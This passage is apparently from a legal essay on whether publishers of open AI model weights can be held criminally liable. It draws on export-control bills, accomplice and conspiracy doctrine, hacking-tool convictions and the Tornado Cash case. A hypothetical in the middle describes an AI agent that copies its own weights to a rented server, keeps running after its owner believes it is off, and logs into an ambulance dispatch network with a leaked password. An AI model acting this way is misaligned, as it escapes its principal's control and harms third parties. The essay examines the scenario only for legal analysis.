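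In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the first export controls aimed specifically at model weights. They covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but not published weights. That May the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Regulators could still limit the exclusion for published material, just as they have long placed special conditions on some published encryption software. A similar exception for weights would face a First Amendment challenge.

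Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban on 29 January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model. His bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, would prohibit importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. It defines AI technology to include anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and its own text contains no exception for published material.

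TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would stop Americans from downloading models such as DeepSeek R1, and that it could bring 20 years in prison and fines of $100 million for companies. Those penalties apply to different offences. The prison term, which comes from existing export law, would apply to wilful violations of the import and export bans. The $100 million fine is for companies that intentionally do AI research with Chinese institutions or transfer research to them, and the bill sets no prison term for that. A foreign researcher with US permanent residence could still be deported after such a conviction, because the bill adds these offences to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies.

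An American who posted weights on a public site would face some risk under the bill. Prosecutors could argue that she exported them when someone in China downloaded the file, and that she acted wilfully if she knew of the ban and expected such downloads. The Commerce Department might restore the exclusion for published technology when it wrote the detailed rules, but the bill would not require it to.

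Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that Hawley's bill could harm America's technical lead. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day he introduced it, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as proposed but not enacted. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Even if it passed, it would punish trade with a particular country, so someone who released a model would not commit an offence under it merely because the model ran a harmful agent in Ohio.

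### What a Section 1960 for AI would need

A legislature copying Section 1960 would first have to define the business it meant to regulate. If it chose "supplying AI models to the public", it would then have to decide whether this covers someone who uploads a file and provides no further service. That question resembles the dispute over custody, and a vague answer would leave people who release model weights as uncertain as mixer developers are now.

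It would also need a licence or registration duty with a prison term for people who ignored it. New York and the EU already require some developers to file with regulators, so a legislature could add a criminal penalty to such a duty. With today's thresholds, the penalty would apply mainly to companies that are likely to comply anyway. Lower thresholds could reach the modifier, but they might also criminalise students and hobbyists who adapt a model without knowing the register exists.

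Subsection (b)(1)(C) would be the hardest part to copy into a law on model weights. A transmitter can know that money was stolen, but model weights normally don't come from a crime, and criminals download the same files as lawful users. The legislature would therefore have to make the crime depend on what the supplier knew about a customer's plans, and specify whether a general awareness of misuse is enough.

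Suppose a law prohibited anyone in the business of supplying AI models or agent software from serving a customer they knew was using it for crime. The laboratory that hosts its model for pay could break that law by keeping open the account that sends fake bank emails, and the maintainer could break it by continuing to serve a thief the police had named. The modifier might escape liability if he gave his model away and had no business, unless the law also covered people who intended to promote crime. The laboratory that uploaded its weights and did nothing more would be hard to convict, because by the time it learned of a criminal user it would no longer be serving anyone.

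## When a person commits a crime with an open model, is its publisher an accomplice?

When someone uses an open model to commit a federal crime, prosecutors could charge the model's publisher under existing law. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(a), a person who aids and abets a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who committed it. But prosecutors would have to prove that the publisher intended to help commit the crime. Most people who publish a general-purpose model expect some strangers to misuse it, and the Supreme Court has held several times that this kind of knowledge is not enough.

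### What an accomplice must do and intend

In *Rosemond v. United States*, Justice Elena Kagan (2014) explained the two elements of aiding and abetting. Justus Rosemond and two companions had driven to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and someone from the car fired several shots. Witnesses disagreed about who fired. Prosecutors said Rosemond was guilty of using a gun in a drug deal even if a companion had fired it, because he had helped with the deal.

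The first element, an act that furthers the crime, is easy to satisfy because even slight help counts. Kagan held that Rosemond's part in the drug sale was enough, even if he had nothing to do with the gun. A prosecutor could therefore argue that uploading a model helps a hacker who later runs it.

The second element, intent, must cover all of the specific crime charged. Someone who means to help with an unarmed drug sale has not aided an armed one. Kagan added that a person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing its full extent, intends that crime even if he joins reluctantly. But he must learn the important facts while he can still act on them, such as by walking away. The trial judge had not told Rosemond's jury this, so the Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back.

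Rosemond was in the car, whereas a person who publishes software may never come near the crime. In a footnote (reproduced by FindLaw), Kagan declined to decide when someone who only incidentally helps a criminal has the necessary intent. Her example was a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in part, pointed out that some of the Court's older cases require purpose while others seem to accept knowledge. *Rosemond* therefore leaves open whether knowledge is enough to convict someone who helps only incidentally, which is the question that matters most to releasers.

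### Selling sugar and morphine

The Supreme Court has dealt with suppliers more directly in conspiracy cases. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), businesses had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up at illegal distilleries. The Court held that selling to a customer known to be distilling illegally does not make the seller part of a conspiracy he knows nothing about.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for conspiring with John Tate, a small-town doctor who was distributing morphine illegally. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the Court's recent summary of the facts. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold Tate at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month,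 about 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

The pharmacy had encouraged Tate's purchases as well as filling his orders. The Court also said that prosecutors need less evidence of what the seller knew when the goods are restricted, such as narcotics and machine guns, than when they are ordinary, such as sugar. Model weights are closer to sugar, because anyone may lawfully download them, even if the model can break into networks. Companies use that ability to test their own networks, though a prosecutor might argue that it makes the model inherently dangerous, like a machine gun.

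Prosecutors had to prove that Storm had an agreement with his co-founders, but not with anyone else, because the business they ran together was itself the alleged crime. Publishing a model is lawful, so to convict a laboratory's staff of conspiring to commit computer intrusion, prosecutors would have to prove the staff agreed that someone should break into computers. An engineer who votes to publish a model despite predicting its misuse has not agreed to a break-in.

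### Three rulings on general-purpose products

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit that victims of an ISIS attack had brought against several social-media companies. The victims said the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had failed to remove its accounts. The Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had served ISIS in the same way as more than a billion other users.

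The Court extended this reasoning to physical goods in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers. Mexico alleged that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to drug cartels. Kagan, who wrote the opinion, had "little doubt" that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico had not named the dealers responsible. According to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy, she wrote that an ordinary merchant is liable only if he goes beyond selling goods on the open market and promotes the crime.

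Mexico also objected to military-style rifles and to guns with Spanish-language names, which it said the cartels prized. Kagan answered that many law-abiding people buy them too. The same reasoning would help a publisher who advertises her model as "uncensored".

In March 2026 the Court considered a company that had received far more specific warnings. Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices in roughly two years that someone had used particular connections to copy music illegally. In that period it cut off 32 subscribers for copyright infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) reversed the ruling against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for its users' infringement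 only if it intended that infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

#### How far the rulings carry into criminal law

All three were civil cases, so none directly limits a criminal prosecution. The law firm Rieders Travis quotes a passage from *Taamneh* in which the Court called the criminal and civil rules on aiding and abetting roughly similar but not identical.

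The gun ruling, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), is the most useful of the three to a criminal defendant. Mexico could sue only if the manufacturers had themselves broken a law on gun sales, and the summary at the head of the Supreme Court's opinion cites § 2(a), the criminal accomplice statute, as the way they might have done so. The Court therefore applied the same accomplice rule that prosecutors would use against a model's publisher.

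*Cox* helps a defendant less. Congress never wrote an accomplice rule into the Copyright Act, and Thomas was reluctant to extend the one judges had created. Section 2(a) is an express accomplice rule, so a judge in a criminal case may accept proof of intent other than encouragement and tailoring. But *Cox* is further authority that a supplier's knowledge is not enough for liability.

Prosecutors could also cite Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion in *Cox*. She agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas's rule too narrow, and wrote that courts can sometimes infer intent from near-certain knowledge. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person, a court could find that he intentionally aided the shooting even if he didn't want it to happen. Cox lacked that knowledge because the notices identified connections rather than people, and a household or a whole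 college might share one connection. A supplier would be at much greater legal risk under her reasoning if a notice identified the customer and the planned crime.

Prosecutors can also collect better evidence than Mexico or the ISIS victims had. Those plaintiffs lost because their complaints did not allege enough, and they wrote those complaints before obtaining the companies' internal documents through the courts. A prosecutor can get a warrant for a developer's private messages before charging her.

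### Backpage and FedEx

Two prosecutions show what kind of evidence can establish that a company intended to help its customers commit crimes, rather than only knew about them. In 2014 the Justice Department charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs by delivering parcels for illegal online pharmacies. In 2018 it seized Backpage, a classified-advertising site, and indicted seven people for facilitating prostitution, among other crimes. Just Security's guide compares the two cases on three points.

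It first considers how specific the help was. Before publishing advertisements, Backpage's employees removed explicit offers of sex for money from them. They also taught advertisers how to word new advertisements to pass moderation. FedEx picked up and delivered parcels.

The next question in the guide is whether the help served criminals in particular. Backpage's advice was useful only to people selling something illegal, while FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as any other customer.

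Finally, it looks at whether the company built its business around the criminals. After its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage pursued that market and hired contractors abroad to create prostitution advertisements. By contrast, online pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business.

Backpage's chief executive and its sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. In November 2023 a jury convicted three more officers, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, but it found Lacey guilty of only one count, money laundering, and deadlocked on most of the others. Even with evidence this strong, jurors struggled to decide what each person had intended.

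FedEx chose a trial by judge rather than jury, and prosecutors dropped the case after four days. Drug regulators and members of Congress had repeatedly warned the company about online pharmacies. But Judge Charles Breyer wanted to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any of those pharmacies. Prosecutors did not explain why they gave up, and the case produced no ruling on how much a delivery company may know about illegal shipments before it becomes liable. Its rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, so the threat of prosecution may be expensive even for a company with a good defence.

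The guide's three points are an inference from two cases, and no court has adopted them as a test. They fit *Direct Sales*, in which the pharmacy gave one criminal customer discounts and pressed him to buy more. For a general-purpose model, prosecutors would look for similar choices, such as publishing instructions for evading the model's safeguards or running a campaign to attract mostly criminal users.

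### The authors of hacking tools

Prosecutors have also won convictions against people who supplied hackers with software. These cases are the closest to a model publisher's, because the defendants wrote or ran programs that other people used to break into computers.

| Tool | Conviction | Main evidence of intent | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely | Taylor Huddleston pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions | He sold it on a hackers' forum, with features for stealing passwords and secretly using webcams, and admitted that he intended some buyers to use it illegally | 33 months |
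| Blackshades, another remote-control program | Alex Yücel pleaded guilty in 2015 to distributing malicious software | It included tools for spreading infections and for locking victims' files until they paid | 57 months |
| Scan4You, a service that tested files against antivirus programs | A jury convicted Ruslans Bondars in 2018 of conspiring to commit computer intrusion and wire fraud, and of aiding and abetting an intrusion | It let customers check whether their malware would escape detection, and promised not to share the files with antivirus companies | 14 years |

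Huddleston's case should worry software developers most, because prosecutors did not accuse him of breaking into anyone's computer himself. IT departments use remote-control programs to repair employees' machines. Huddleston said he meant NanoCore as a cheap program of this kind, and that he disabled the copies of customers he caught misusing it. But he sold it on a forum where many buyers wanted to spy on strangers. He admitted intent in his plea, so no court had to decide whether the program's features and the forum were enough to prove it.

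Blackshades was harder to defend because it included a ready-made ransom demand, which has few legitimate uses. Yücel also employed staff to market the program and support its buyers.

Scan4You is the only one of the three cases in which a jury weighed the evidence. Bondars's partner, Jurijs Martisevs, pleaded guilty before the trial. Lawful services also test files against many antivirus programs, but they normally share suspicious files with antivirus companies to improve detection. Scan4You promised to keep files secret because its customers wanted their malware to go undetected. One customer tested malware there that was later used to steal about 40 million payment-card numbers from a large American retailer.

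All three defendants took money from hackers and designed some part of the product for them. Prosecutors have apparently never charged the makers of Metasploit, a free toolkit for breaking into computers, although criminals have used it for years. Its makers offer it to security professionals for finding weaknesses in systems they have permission to test. A model that is good at hacking would be more like Metasploit than Blackshades if its publisher offered it to the same people for the same purpose.

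### One break-in and four releasers

Suppose Carl builds an agent on an open-weight model and tells it to break into a dental clinic's server. The agent copies 4,000 patient records, which Carl sells. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and Carl faces up to five years in prison because he did it for profit. He is clearly guilty because he ordered the break-in, and prosecutors can ask who aided him.

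The table applies *Rosemond* to the four example releasers, assuming in each case that Carl used that person's model or software.

| Releaser | Act that helped Carl | Intent that the break-in succeed | Knew in time to stop helping? | Accomplice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that uploads weights and does nothing further | Uploaded the file | No evidence | No | Almost certainly not |
| Laboratory that also sells access | Ran the model for Carl | None at first; arguable if it serves him after a specific warning | Only after the warning | Unsettled after the warning |
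| Modifier who advertises to criminals | Removed the safeguards and promoted the result | Strong, if he promoted it for break-ins | Yes | Probably |
| Maintainer of agent software | Ran updates and charged for each run | Depends on what she did for Carl | Only if she learned of his plan | Depends on her later help |

The laboratory that only uploaded the weights treated Carl like every other user, and *Smith & Wesson* gives it a strong defense. Galeotti's statement that developers must have criminal intent to be guilty also supports that defense. An internal forecast that hackers would use the model would show only the kind of knowledge the gun manufacturers had, which was not enough to make them liable.

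The laboratory that sells access is in the same position until somebody warns it. If the clinic's security firm sends it Carl's account number and a record of his attempts to get in, and the laboratory keeps running the model for him, prosecutors could compare it to Rosemond, who took part in the drug deal. The defence would compare it to FedEx and to the gun-shop owner in Kagan's footnote. No Supreme Court ruling decides between these comparisons. If a manager raised Carl's usage limit so that his agent could try more passwords, the laboratory would look much more like the drug seller in *Direct Sales*.

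The modifier is easier to convict, but his advertising may not prove that he intended to help with Carl's crime. He recommended his model for emptying bank accounts, and Carl used it to steal dental records. Kagan required intent to help with the specific crime charged, but left open whether an accomplice is also guilty of other crimes that naturally follow from the one he meant to assist. If the modifier had told Carl how to get into the clinic's server, prosecutors would not need to rely on his advertising.

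The maintainer's legal position depends on her dealings with Carl. If he tells her that the clinic's server locks him out after five wrong passwords, and she changes the program to get around the lock, she has given him specific help with a crime she knows about. His use of the program is weak evidence of her intent if she only publishes an update that makes it faster for everyone.

A conspiracy charge would require an agreement, but the maintainer and Carl could make one without saying so explicitly. If Carl explains the problem and the maintainer solves it so that he can get in, jurors could infer an agreement from the exchange. The first laboratory has never communicated with Carl, so it has made no agreement with him.

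### When the warning comes after release

Suppose the FBI tells the first laboratory in March that a gang is using its model to break into hospital computer networks. The laboratory cannot disable the gang's copies, and it helped the gang only by uploading the file, before it knew about the gang. Under *Rosemond*, knowledge that comes too late for an accomplice to act on it does not prove intent.

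The laboratory also does not become an accomplice by failing to recall the weights. Kagan wrote in *Smith & Wesson* that failing to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the person had an independent duty to act. Even if a legislature created a duty to recall published weights, nobody could fulfill it.

The laboratory can still take down the download page. If the FBI warned it that a second gang was about to download the model, leaving the page up would look worse. Prosecutors would still have to show that the laboratory wanted to help that gang, when thousands of lawful users rely on the same page. They would have a stronger case if an engineer knowingly answered a gang member's technical question or wrote an improvement that the gang had requested.

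The content of a warning matters more than the number of warnings. Cox received more than 160,000 notices without learning who was copying music. A single message that names the customer, describes the planned crime and arrives before the provider helps that customer again would be much stronger evidence.

Just Security's guide suggests that prosecutors might also charge developers directly with a crime that requires only recklessness if the developers ignore repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm and refuse to adopt feasible safeguards. This risk is greater for a laboratory that runs the model itself or is preparing another release, because it can still adopt safeguards.

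### Wilful blindness

A releaser might try to avoid such warnings. The leading modern case on wilful blindness, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), involved a company that copied a competitor's deep fryer. The company bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no US patent markings, and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied the design. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find wilful blindness on these facts. Although this was a civil patent case, the Court drew the test from criminal law.

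Prosecutors could make their best argument against a laboratory whose own tests show that its model can break into hospital networks. Suppose security firms send the laboratory the names of gangs that use the model, and a manager orders staff to close the abuse inbox so that nobody reads the reports. The laboratory then publishes an improved version, which the gangs adopt. Prosecutors would say that the manager's willful blindness counts as knowledge, and that under *Rosemond* a person who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it intends it. On that argument, they could convict him without evidence that he wanted anyone to break into a hospital.

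The defence would reply that wilful blindness can prove knowledge but not intent. In *United States v. Reyes* (2002), the federal appeals court in New York held that wilful blindness can show that a defendant knew a conspiracy's unlawful aims, but not that he intended to join it. The defence could add that *Rosemond* was about people who take part in a crime together, and that Kagan expressly said the opinion did not address people who only help incidentally.

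The defence is even stronger for a laboratory that publishes weights and never closes an inbox. Publishing does give up the ability to watch users, but researchers have other reasons to publish, such as letting outsiders test and improve a model. A general belief that criminals will download the model is also not a belief about any particular crime. The manager cannot claim that his belief was only general, because he closed the inbox to avoid reading the names of particular gangs. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a jury that he published the improved version to help those gangs, rather than to serve everyone else who wanted it.

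## When no person directed the agent, who has committed a crime?

Carl ordered the break-in at the dental clinic, so prosecutors could start with his crime and ask who had helped him. But an AI agent may break into a computer that nobody told it to enter. Prosecutors then have no principal, the person who commits the crime, and so no crime that an accomplice could have aided.

Suppose Mina, a student, downloads an open-weight model and builds an agent on it. She gives the agent $300 in cryptocurrency and tells it to earn money from small programming jobs online. The agent rents a server, copies the weights there, and pays the monthly bill out of its earnings. Mina loses interest and switches off her laptop, thinking this stops the agent. In the seventh week, the copy on the server takes a job that needs more computing power than the agent can afford. It finds a leaked password, logs in to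 the network of an ambulance dispatch company, and runs the job on the company's machines.

A human freelancer who did this would be guilty of computer intrusion. The agent cannot be guilty, because criminal law applies only to humans and legal persons such as companies. Mina asked the agent only for honest work, and the laboratory that published the weights has never heard of her.

Prosecutors can convict an accomplice without convicting the principal. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for helping a tax official take illegal gifts, although a jury had acquitted the official of some of the same charges. But prosecutors must prove that somebody committed the crime. A conspiracy charge doesn't help them either, because conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people.

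Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* accepts this but questions whether existing criminal law is adequate, because that law depends on a guilty mind. No exemption covers what Mina's agent did, but nobody involved had the state of mind that the statute requires.

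### Causing a crime through an innocent agent

A thief can't escape conviction by using someone who doesn't know about the theft. If he tells a hotel porter that a stranger's suitcase is his own and has the porter load it into a taxi, he has stolen the suitcase. Lawyers call the porter an innocent agent. In *United States v. Giles* (1937), a bank teller held back deposit slips, which caused unsuspecting bookkeepers to enter false figures in the ledger. The Supreme Court upheld the teller's conviction for making false entries, although he had not written them himself.

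Federal law now contains this rule in 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), which punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if he or another person did it directly. Prosecutors using § 2(b) don't have to show that whoever carried out the act is guilty of a crime. They would hardly need § 2(b) against a hacker who directs an AI agent to break into a network, because he has simply used a tool, as a burglar uses a crowbar.

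The word "willfully" makes it difficult to prosecute Mina or the laboratory under § 2(b). Courts generally require the defendant to have the state of mind that the underlying crime demands. Neither Mina nor the laboratory wanted the agent to enter anyone's network, whereas the teller wanted the ledger to be wrong.

Prosecutors might use test statistics to argue that the laboratory knew agents built on its model would log in to systems without permission. If the laboratory's tests showed this happening in 3 of every 10,000 runs, and users started a million runs a day, it could expect about 300 unauthorised logins daily. It would be practically certain that some would happen, and practical certainty normally counts as knowledge. But a construction firm with 50,000 employees can also predict that a few will die at work over ten years, and courts do not treat it as having knowingly killed them.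 Even if a court accepted the statistics as proof of knowledge, § 2(b) requires the defendant to have willed the act.

A releaser who plants the behaviour deliberately is in a very different position. If he trains a model to enter hospital networks whenever it can, and publishes it as a coding assistant, Mina becomes his innocent agent. He has willfully caused the intrusion even though he did not choose the hospital.

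### Hacking offences require a person to intend the access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains several offences that might seem to fit the break-in. All of them require intent at some point:

| Offence | State of mind about entering the computer | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional | None required |
| Sending a program or command that causes damage | Entry not required, but the defendant must knowingly cause the sending | Intentional |
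| Entering without authorisation and recklessly causing damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Entering without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional | None required |

Under the Act, recklessness matters only once a person has intentionally entered a computer. There is no crime of recklessly letting software enter one. A laboratory that ignored every warning about its model could therefore be reckless without committing any of these offences.

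An early case under the Act shows why intent to enter matters. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next by guessing passwords and exploiting software flaws. He tried to limit how often it copied itself but misjudged the rate, and it crashed machines across the country. Morris said he had not meant to damage anything, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) the federal appeals court in New York upheld his conviction because the law then required intent only for the unauthorised access. He did not choose each computer the worm entered, but unlike the laboratory, he had written a program to enter computers he had no right to use.

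Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, warned companies in July that an agent could "go rogue and engage in autonomous hacking", exposing them to criminal and civil liability under existing law. The warning about criminal liability is most convincing when a company learns what its agent is doing and lets it continue. If Mina discovers the server in week eight, reads its logs and keeps paying for it because the agent earns well, prosecutors could argue that she is now intentionally using the agent to access the company's network. The laboratory has no password to Mina's server, so it could not stop the agent even if it found out.

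Money laundering requires the proceeds of a crime. If nobody committed a crime when the agent broke in, the fee it earned using the stolen computing power was arguably not the proceeds of one.

### When the break-in kills someone

If the agent's programming job overloaded the dispatch system for three hours and a man having a heart attack died waiting for an ambulance, state prosecutors could consider crimes that don't require intent. Many states punish reckless endangerment, or creating a serious risk of death or injury, even if nobody is hurt. Recklessly killing someone is usually manslaughter or reckless homicide. Some states also punish criminally negligent homicide, where the defendant failed to notice a risk so obvious that missing it was a gross departure from ordinary care.

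These crimes better address the problem of the missing principal, because prosecutors would charge the laboratory with its own act of publishing the weights. They would not have to show that the agent committed a crime, but they would have to show that publishing was reckless or grossly negligent and that it caused the danger or the death.

#### The Ford Pinto

Three teenagers died in August 1978 when a van hit their Ford Pinto in Indiana, and the state prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide. The reckless-homicide law was newer than the car, so prosecutors had to prove that Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars in roughly the six weeks before the crash, rather than in designing the fuel tank. Ford had announced a recall that June. Defence witnesses also said that the Pinto was standing still when the van hit it at about 50 miles an hour, a collision that other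 small cars might not have survived either.

Just Security's guide treats Ford's acquittal as a sign of how hard it is to convict a manufacturer of recklessness. That is probably right, but the jurors could also have acquitted because they thought any small car would have burned or that Ford had too little time to act. A laboratory cannot recall published weights, so prosecutors would have to focus on the decision to publish. That decision is equivalent to Ford's design decision, which the Indiana jury could not punish.

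#### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal crash investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

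A year after the crash, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave little explanation, and the investigators had not yet published their findings, so the decision is weak evidence of what the law allows. Prosecutors did charge the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television programme. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

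Uber had employed Vasquez to watch the road, and prosecutors could blame her for not doing so. No one had the job of watching Mina's agent. Mina is the nearest equivalent to Vasquez, but she thought she had turned the agent off.

#### Knoller's dogs

Marjorie Knoller's murder case depended on what she knew about her dogs. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to control them. The trial judge thought murder required knowing that her conduct was highly likely to kill, while an appeal court thought it enough that she disregarded a risk of serious injury. California's Supreme Court held that murder required awareness of endangering life, and sent the case back. A trial judge then reinstated her murder conviction and sentenced her to 15 years to life.

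Knoller could have muzzled the dogs on any day until the attack. A laboratory cannot restrain its model after uploading the weights, so prosecutors would have to find the warnings in its records from before the release. A laboratory's case would start to resemble Knoller's if it saw its model break into dozens of networks during closed trials and then published it against the advice of its own staff. If the laboratory had only predicted in general terms that AI agents may someday hurt people, its case would not resemble hers.

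### Would testing a model make its developer easier to convict?

Recklessness requires proof that the laboratory was aware of the risk. Test results help prosecutors prove this, but they may also help the defence argue that the laboratory was justified in taking the risk.

| Evidence | How prosecutors could use it | How the defence could answer |
|---|---|---|
| A test in which the model entered a network without being told to | The laboratory knew of this particular risk | It reduced the behaviour and tested again before release |
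| A published assessment calling the risk low | The laboratory knew there was some risk | It studied the risk and told users about it |
| A tester's memo advising against release | Managers knew and went ahead anyway | They considered the advice and recorded why they disagreed |
| No tests at all | A careful developer would have looked | The laboratory honestly believed the model was safe |

Suppose one laboratory tests its model for three months, finds unauthorised logins in 40 of every 10,000 runs, trains the model until the rate falls to 3, and publishes both figures. A second laboratory runs no tests. Prosecutors can easily show that the first laboratory knew of the risk, but will struggle to show that it disregarded it. The second has a poor excuse for not testing, but it could escape a recklessness charge because prosecutors may not be able to prove that it knew of any risk.

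Testing can therefore make one element of the crime easier to prove, even if it makes a conviction less likely overall. Criminally negligent homicide would apply more readily to the laboratory that ran no tests, but only because the man died. If the agent had entered the network and harmed nobody, that laboratory could not be charged with negligent hacking, because there is no such crime.

Avoiding tests is still a poor legal strategy. If a manager cancels them because he strongly suspects what they will show, prosecutors can argue wilful blindness. Laws such as California's SB 53 also require large developers to make disclosures about risk. A laboratory that runs the tests, gets an alarming result and hides it is in the worst position. Just Security's guide recommends documented risk assessment as the best protection, and predicts that expectations of reasonable care will rise as the risks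 become better understood. It also warns that aggressive prosecutors may try charges based on lesser states of mind, partly to create new precedent.

#### Causation

Prosecutors would also have to prove that publishing the weights caused the man's death. The agent's lack of legal personhood helps them in one respect. When someone freely decides to commit a crime, courts often treat that decision as breaking the causal chain between an earlier person's conduct and the harm. An agent's output is not a human decision, so whoever published the weights could not rely on it to break the chain in this way.

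The defence would have better arguments about the other links in the causal chain. Mina built the agent, gave it money and never checked the server. The dispatch company left a leaked password in use. A court might find that these failures were foreseeable and that the laboratory still caused the death, but a jury would have to follow many steps between the upload and the ambulance's late arrival.

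The laboratory could also argue that Mina would otherwise have used another open model. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a federal drug law required a dealer's heroin to be a but-for cause of a user's death, meaning that the user would have lived without it. State homicide law usually starts from a similar test. Nobody can know whether a different model would have broken into the same company, and this uncertainty helps the defence because prosecutors must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt.

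### Companies and their officers

An American company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railway's assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates to a favoured customer, and the Supreme Court upheld both his conviction and the company's. For the company to be guilty, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

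Just Security's guide predicts that companies will face more liability of this kind as AI agents take over employees' work, and suggests that courts might ask whether an agent acted within the scope of its "employment". But in *New York Central*, the railway could be held liable because its manager had committed a crime. If an agent cannot commit a crime, there is no crime for which a company can be held liable in this way. Even if courts removed this obstacle, the rule would apply to a business that uses an agent for its own work, and Mina's agent earned nothing for the laboratory.

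In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew, which made it easier to prove what a company knew. Prosecutors could use that approach if one engineer saw the model break into a test network and another knew that ambulance services were adopting it. Some later courts have doubted the approach, and combining employees' knowledge does not establish an intent that none of them had.

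The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further and can make an executive guilty of a violation he took no part in. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. John Park, its president, worked in Philadelphia and had delegated the cleaning. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. He was fined $50 on each of five counts.

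The food and drug law made it a crime to hold food in such conditions and required no proof of a guilty mind. The doctrine works mainly with criminal statutes that have no such requirement. The main AI safety laws carry civil penalties, so they create no comparable crime for which a laboratory's chief executive could be prosecuted. *Park* also allows officers to argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation. An executive could not use that defence for the decision to publish the weights, but might for what happened to them afterwards.

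### The conviction of Alexey Pertsev

A Dutch court has gone further than any American court in holding developers criminally responsible for what their software does by itself. On 14 May 2024, the District Court of Oost-Brabant (2024) convicted Alexey Pertsev, Storm's co-founder, of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The charge covered 535,809 ether, worth about $1.2 billion, from 36 hacks.

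The court rejected the argument by Pertsev's lawyers that any laundering was done by the users. Dutch law punishes anyone who hides where criminal property came from or who owns it, and the court held that a person can do this without possessing the property. It found that Tornado Cash itself broke the link between deposits and withdrawals, so it was more than a tool that users operated. The court attributed the laundering to Pertsev and his co-founders because they had designed the software, released it and kept developing it.

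The judges accepted that taking Tornado Cash offline was practically impossible. But they refused to see Pertsev as a "powerless third party", according to Peters & Peters' *If Craig David made court cases…* (2024). The contracts ran by themselves because he and his colleagues chose to build them that way. If Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in the means, according to the court's own summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). The founders' transfer of governance to token holders in 2020 did not help him, because the founders had kept 30% of the votes and the token holders could not change the contracts either.

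The court needed to find only that Pertsev knew the deposits came from crime or consciously accepted that they did. It pointed out that launderers were known to use mixers, and it cited messages he had received from investigators and group chats about the hacks. He had nevertheless continued to promote Tornado Cash and improve its anonymity. The website's screening of sanctioned wallets did not persuade the judges, because users could easily get around it. They also thought it irrelevant that lawyers had told him FinCEN's rules did not apply.

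Conscious acceptance is closer to American recklessness than to purpose, which American law normally requires of an accomplice. That difference alone could explain why Dutch judges convicted Pertsev of laundering while Storm's jury could not agree.

#### What a prosecutor could take from it

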